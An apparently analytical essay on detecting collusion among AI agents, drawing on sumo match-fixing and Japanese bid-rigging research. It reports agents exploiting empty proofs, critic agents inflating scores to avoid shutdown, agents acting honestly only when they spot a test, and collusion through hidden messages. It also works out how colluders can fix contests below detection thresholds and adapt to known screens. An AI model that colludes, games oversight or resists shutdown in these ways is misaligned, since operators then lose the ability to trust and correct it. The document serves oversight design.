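The objecting agents explained how the cheating worked, which the solution times could not show. One audited the library, found that the proofs were empty and privately warned three other agents. Another reproduced the flaw in its own test, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others staged a boycott or asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats, and several proposed technical fixes. An auditor with these reports would have known which proofs to check and what to look for, and could have confirmed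 the flaw without trusting the agents that reported it.

But the agents sent their complaints through a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or dispute a claim. Some reports would have come too late anyway. One agent warned publicly that the exploit had already been used on every problem. An operator who wants to act on such reports probably needs an automatic response, such as pausing the award of credit until someone has checked the claim.

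Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 (63%) objected. If each informed agent objected independently at that rate, three of them would all keep quiet about 5% of the time. The agents were not fully independent, since they warned one another and watched what others did. Still, copies of a single model, given the same rule against cheating but different personas, made different choices. This somewhat eases the worry that if one copy colludes, all the others will too.

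The rate may not hold in other settings. At least one objector suspected that the organisers had planted the problems to see whether agents would cheat, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better. Agents also have reasons to make false reports. In a competition, an accusation can remove a rival, and the agents that demanded lost credit back stood to gain. Others may keep quiet to protect a peer, just as the critics inflated scores to prevent a shutdown.

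An operator can therefore treat an agent's report much like an insider's allegation in sumo, as a reason to test the agents it names. The operator could compare the results of accused and unaccused agents, provided the accusers had not already seen those results. It could also plant known violations and false leads to measure how often agents report each.

Whistleblowing is likely to work better in a large group than in a two-player debate, where there may be no bystander, so one of the debaters would have to report the collusion. An operator could offer debaters more for reporting a proposal to collude than they would gain by accepting it, but it would have to verify each report so that debaters couldn't invent proposals. If the collusion is tacit, there may be no proposal to report.

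## What colluders can gain while staying below detection

Colluders who know how a test works can always pass it by fixing few enough contests. When the test counts wins, the number they can fix undetected grows only with the square root of the length of the record. Over a long record, they can therefore fix many contests, but only a tiny share of the total. This should reassure an operator more if the harm comes from the average result than if it comes from a single one.

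### The square-root limit

As in the earlier calculations, take two equally strong debaters and count only the n contests in which one of them is on the margin. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test flags the pair if the win rate is more than 2.33 standard errors of 0.5/√n above one half, which is a threshold of

0.5 + 1.16/√n

Suppose the colluders accept at most an even chance that the test flags them. They can raise their true win rate to the threshold but no further, since at that point luck puts the observed rate above it half the time. The most they can shift the win rate is therefore 1.16/√n. As in sumo, the share of fixed contests is twice that shift, so the number they can fix is

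2 × (1.16/√n) × n = 2.33√n

| Contests on the margin | Contests colluders can fix | Share fixed | Extra wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 23% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 230 | 2.3% | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,300 | 0.23% | 1,200 |

More cautious colluders, who accept only a 10% chance of being flagged, can fix about 100 of 10,000 contests, or about 1,000 of a million.

The tester has to add up the whole record to get this benefit. Suppose a tester splits a million contests into 100 batches, tests each batch separately, and sets the thresholds so that an honest pair has a 1% chance of being flagged across all 100. Colluders who accept a 50% chance of being flagged overall can then fix about 12,600 contests, compared with 2,300 when the tester adds up the whole record.

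The calculation assumes that the tester knows the honest win rate. Suppose some honest debaters try slightly harder and win 51% of the time. To avoid flagging them, the tester has to raise the threshold by one percentage point. Colluders whose honest win rate is 50% can then fix another 2% of their contests, however long the record is. In a million contests, that adds 20,000 fixes to the 2,300 that the original threshold allowed.

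The tester also has to know which contests matter. Suppose 10,000 out of a million debates matter to the colluders, but the tester can only check the favoured debater's record over the whole million. The colluders can then fix 2,300 of the 10,000, compared with 230 if the tester could check those 10,000 separately. If the favoured debater repays each extra win by losing a debate that doesn't matter, its total stays the same and the colluders can fix all 10,000. Sumo wrestlers usually returned wins in ordinary matches, so Duggan and Levitt would have missed much of the rigging if they had looked only at overall win rates.

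### Training runs and single approvals

The limit is reassuring when a developer uses the results for training. If a model is trained on a million debates to learn which arguments should win, 1,200 wrong results from undetected collusion would be about one in 800. An honest judge that errs 10% of the time would add about 100,000.

This is less reassuring if the colluders only fix debates on one topic. If they can fix 2,300 debates without being detected, they could decide every debate on a topic that comes up 2,300 times. A separate test of that topic would limit them to about 110, so a developer should test important topics separately and use a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

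The limit on what colluders can gain undetected gives almost no protection when a single action can do the damage. A monitor might approve thousands of harmless actions honestly and then let through one that copies a model's files to an outside server. If honest monitors sometimes miss such actions, one wrong approval is only weak evidence that this monitor colluded. By the time there are enough approvals to test for collusion, the files have already been copied. For actions like this, the operator needs to stop a bad approval from taking effect, for example by requiring a second check by a person or an unrelated model.

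### Bids that no competitor would make

Economists who study bid-rigging have found tests that assume much less about honest behaviour. In a typical auction for public works, firms submit sealed bids, the lowest bid wins, and the government pays the winner the amount it bid. A cartel chooses the winner in advance and has its other members bid higher.

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues examined about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese municipalities and 78,000 held by a national ministry in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2021). They found a gap just above the winning bids. In the municipal auctions, half the losing bids exceeded the winning bid by no more than 2% of the reserve price (the most the government will pay), but very few were almost equal to the winning bid.

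Suppose a firm bids in 1,000 auctions and wins 200. If it had bid 2% more each time, it would have received 2% more for each contract it still won. The higher bids would have been more profitable unless they had cost the firm at least four of its 200 wins. In general, a competing firm's bids have to satisfy

(1 + ρ) × D(ρ) ≤ D(0)

where D(0) is the share of auctions it expects to win and D(ρ) is the share it would expect to win if it raised every bid by the fraction ρ. If there is a gap above the winning bids, a small increase loses almost no contracts and the inequality fails.

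The tester doesn't need to know the firm's costs, because the inequality holds for any cost that isn't negative, whatever firms know about each other. It requires that firms' expectations are right on average and that winning one contract doesn't change the cost of the next. Under these assumptions, extreme forms of the gap rule out competition altogether.

Firms could also have gained by bidding lower. Chassang and colleagues calculate that a 2% cut would have raised a firm's chance of winning by 349% in the municipal auctions and 307% in the national ones. In the municipal auctions, a firm would have won about 4.5 times as often, so the cut would have raised its expected profit if its profit margin was above about 2.6% of its bid.

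Other comparisons suggest that collusion is the reason. The Japanese competition authority accused four bidding rings whose auctions are in the national data. In three of them, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. Firms in the fourth, which supplied pre-stressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time. The gap was also much smaller among low bids, where a cartel is less likely. Chassang and colleagues still caution that a firm can fail the test without colluding, since the test shows only that it was not competing.

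Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, describe a similar test for auctions with a secret reserve price. If every bid is above the reserve price, the firms bid again. If the firms are competing and the two lowest bids were nearly equal the first time, those two bidders should swap places about half the time. In Japanese auctions from 2003 to 2005, the lowest bidder stayed lowest in more than 95% of rebids, even after near-ties. The second- and third-lowest bidders did swap places about half the time, so a general feature of rebidding is unlikely to explain why the lowest bidder so rarely changed.

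Debaters don't place bids that they could raise by 2%, but the same reasoning applies when the record shows that an agent knew of a better option and didn't take it. For example, it would apply if the record showed that GPT-Red regularly submitted attacks weaker than drafts it had already tried.

### Cartels that adapt to the screen

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a screen still helps once cartels respond to it, and shows that a badly chosen screen can even create a cartel.

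Suppose two firms could evenly split a profit of 1 each year by keeping their prices high, and each values next year's profit at 40% of this year's. Keeping to the deal is worth 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 + …, or about 0.83, to each firm. Undercutting the other firm earns nearly 1 now and nothing later, because prices then collapse. Each firm would therefore cheat, and no cartel would form.

Suppose a regulator announces a heavy fine for both firms if prices ever change abruptly, since abrupt changes often mark the start or end of a cartel. A firm that undercuts the other now brings the fine on itself. If the fine is worth more than about 0.17 in today's money, both firms do better by keeping prices high, which also passes the regulator's test.

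Ortner and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call asymptotically safe tests, which include the test for missing close bids. Given enough data, a firm that competes will almost certainly pass such a test, whatever the other firms do. A cartel then can't use the regulator to threaten its members, because any member can leave, compete and pass. Ortner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, these tests don't noticeably widen the range of deals a cartel can enforce.

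A safe test can also destroy a cartel that knows exactly how the test works. Consider an example in which two firms have no production costs, the highest allowed price is 1, and each firm pays 0.03 to prepare its bid. This bidding cost is realistic, since one study of Californian highway contracts put it at 2.2% to 3.9% of the estimated cost of the work. The cartel does best when both firms bid 1 every time, which leaves a joint profit of 0.94 per auction.

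The regulator flags firms that too often lose by a tiny amount. Competing firms would seldom do this, because a firm that kept losing narrowly could win far more contracts by bidding slightly less. To avoid being flagged, the cartel has to accept a lower winning price in some auctions.

That small loss grows with each auction further back from the test. Firms that are only just patient enough to collude can sustain a price no higher than the cartel's average future profit divided by 0.94. With a future profit of 0.94, they can charge 1 and earn 0.94 again. If the test reduces future profit to 0.90, the highest price they can sustain is 0.957, which leaves 0.897 after the cost of the bids. One auction earlier, the firms have slightly less to lose by cheating, so the sustainable price is lower still. If the test is far enough in the future, profit at the start falls to almost nothing. Ortner,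 Chassang and Kawai (2025) prove this for firms whose patience is at or slightly above the minimum, in the *Online Appendix* to a newer version of the paper. More patient firms may be able to adapt and keep much of their profit.

In this model, the cartels that survive adjust their bids until they almost never fail the test. An operator who sees no flags therefore can't conclude that nobody is colluding. But a test that never raises a flag may still limit what colluders can gain.

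Ortner and colleagues also looked for signs that real cartels adapt to screens. They found very few close bids, and few winning bids close to the reserve price, in about 400 auctions held in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura from 2007 to 2009. A cartel trying to avoid a screen for close bids would produce this pattern, but it would then fail the test for missing close bids. The evidence is only suggestive, because a cartel with a mediator who coordinates its bids could produce the same shortage of close bids without trying to avoid screens.

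An AI developer could easily repeat the regulator's mistake by retiring both debaters whenever the results between them change abruptly. If the two debaters had settled into a truce, either one would cause its own retirement by starting to compete. It would be safer to judge each debater separately, using a test that an honest debater passes even if its opponent is colluding.

### Firms that learned how they had been caught

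In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) picked 240 Japanese construction firms whose bids looked rigged. In February 2019 they sent letters to 107 of these firms, chosen at random in groups that often bid together. Each letter explained the test that had flagged the firm and showed the firm its own results.

The auctions used a score that combined price and quality. When two competing firms nearly tie on score, either could have won, so narrow losers should on average bid the same price as narrow winners. In a rigged auction, a cartel may assign the contract to a low-quality firm with a low price, and a better firm then has to bid a much higher price to lose. The table shows how much more the narrow losers bid. The t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about two is unlikely to be due to chance.

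| Firms | Extra price before the letters | t-value | Extra price after | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 2.0% | 3.54 | 0.3% | 0.78 |
| Received no letter | 1.9% | 3.78 | 1.4% | 3.77 |

The firms that got a letter apparently learned to pass the test, which compares near-tied bids, but they showed no sign of starting to compete. Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price. Losing firms became more likely to bid above the reserve price, which guaranteed that they would lose and removed them from the comparison. Regulators already treat it as a warning sign when qualified firms don't really take part, so this change made the firms look more suspicious by that measure.

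The 240 firms formed only 26 groups, so the experiment is smaller than it looks. The change in the price gap was more extreme than under about 95% of the other possible assignments of the letters. A second test explained in the same letters also changed in the expected direction, but that change could easily have been chance. The letters came from researchers and involved no fine or publicity. By contrast, dealers on the NASDAQ stock market changed their quotes at once when newspapers reported that they might be colluding, and in sumo the excess wins disappeared while the press was watching.

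### Hidden messages and visible results

Agents can in theory hide messages in ordinary text so well that nobody could detect them from the text alone, according to work that Mohsin and Rahman cite. They also cite an experiment by Das and colleagues in which a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer colluders after the colluders were warned about it.

Perfectly hidden messages would defeat any monitor that reads only the conversation, but they don't hide what the agents do next, such as a debater losing after a secret request to lose. The square-root limit is the same whether the colluders agreed through an undetectable code, an open chat or no messages at all. On Mohsin and Rahman's committees, the votes alone were usually enough to identify successful collusion afterwards.

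Colluders can still use hidden messages to stay within the limit. They could agree on which contests are worth fixing, keep count of how many they have fixed, and arrange to return favours where nobody is monitoring them. They could also share information that doesn't affect any result the operator records. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) found that monitoring and paraphrasing were both limited defences against such messages. An operator who can't rule out hidden messages should therefore put more effort into recording results, including those that seem unimportant.

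### Keeping the choice of test secret

The letters to Japanese firms suggest that operators should not tell agents which test they will face. Colluders who know that the tester counts wins on the margin can limit those wins and take their gains elsewhere. If the tester might instead look at reversals, unmentioned flaws or leniency towards one model family, colluders have to hold back on all of these.

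A secret test can leak, especially when models learn from published research, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that the test is fair to honest agents. The operator can address both problems by publishing a list of possible tests and drawing one at random after the contests end. Colluders who have read the list still have to prepare for every test on it.

The operator can also run all 20 tests, but each then needs a false-alarm rate of 0.05% to keep the overall rate at about 1% or below. This raises the number of contests that colluders can fix undetected on any one test from 230 to about 330 out of 10,000, a modest increase given that running all the tests closes off 19 other ways to gain.

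A good test doesn't need to be secret. In Ortner and colleagues' model, the firms know exactly what the test is and when it will happen, yet a fragile cartel still loses nearly all its profit.

Uncertainty about outcomes can also weaken collusion. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) found that when a Japanese ministry began to score proposals partly on subjective quality, cartels could no longer be sure that their chosen firm would win, and winning bids fell. An unpredictable debate judge would similarly make it hard for debaters to tell whether a partner had kept a promise, but its verdicts would be less useful.

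### Random audits

An auditor can do better than the square-root limit if a single case is enough to establish that an agent broke a rule. Suppose an auditor examines a random 5% of a monitor's approvals and can tell whether the monitor read the required log. If the monitor gives k approvals without reading the log, the auditor has a 0.95ᵏ chance of finding none of them. With 13 such approvals, the monitor has about an even chance of escaping detection. That number is the same whether the monitor gives a thousand approvals in total or a million, although the auditor's workload grows with the total.

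This works only for violations that an honest monitor would not commit. If the auditor finds an error that the monitor might have missed by accident, the auditor must again judge by how often such errors occur, and the square-root limit still applies.

Random audits are a poor defence against a single decisive approval, since checking 5% of approvals misses it 95% of the time. The auditor should therefore check more often when more is at stake. In the earlier example, where a caught monitor loses 20, deterring an approval worth 10 to the colluders required an audit rate of 50%. If the approval is worth more than 20, even certain detection would not deter them, so the check has to happen before the action runs.

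Colluders might keep their approvals just below the level that brings extra scrutiny. Companies seem to do this with mergers, which cluster just under the size at which American authorities must be notified, according to research that Ortner and colleagues cite. If the audit rate rises gradually with the stakes, colluders have no such threshold to stay under.

Deterrence also requires a penalty that lasts. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly modify a penalised agent at almost no cost and deploy it under a new name with a clean reputation. Audits would still expose bad approvals, but the threat of being caught would be a weaker deterrent. An operator could reduce this problem by attaching an agent's record to its whole model family.

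### Agents that recognise a test

Tests with planted errors are useful only if the agent treats them like ordinary work. In the earlier example, a monitor catches 90% of errors in other model families' work but only 80% in its own family's. If it recognises 80% of the planted errors as tests and behaves honestly on those, the gap in the test shrinks from ten percentage points to two. The tester then needs about 6,400 planted errors in each group instead of 330 to detect the gap, and no number is enough if the monitor recognises every test.

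This is a serious objection to relying on planted errors, particularly as models become better at spotting artificial situations. But the operator can also have someone check a random sample of real work after the monitor has judged it. The monitor can't recognise the sample as a test, because it was ordinary work when the monitor judged it. The same is true of the sumo method, which uses the results of real contests. Checking real work takes more effort, since nobody knows in advance where the errors are, and if errors are rare the sample has to be large.

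An agent that can't reliably tell tests from real work may mistake a test for real work and collude on it. If planted cases resemble ordinary ones closely enough, the agent can avoid exposure only by behaving honestly in both. The operator then gets honest work but doesn't learn whether the agent would otherwise have colluded.

The operator can test for collusion by announcing an audit before a randomly chosen half of the contests. If a debater loses to a particular opponent only when it expects no audit, that would suggest collusion, since an honest debater that tried harder under audit should do so against every opponent. However, an agent that recognizes the announcement as a test could behave the same in both halves, so finding no difference would prove little.
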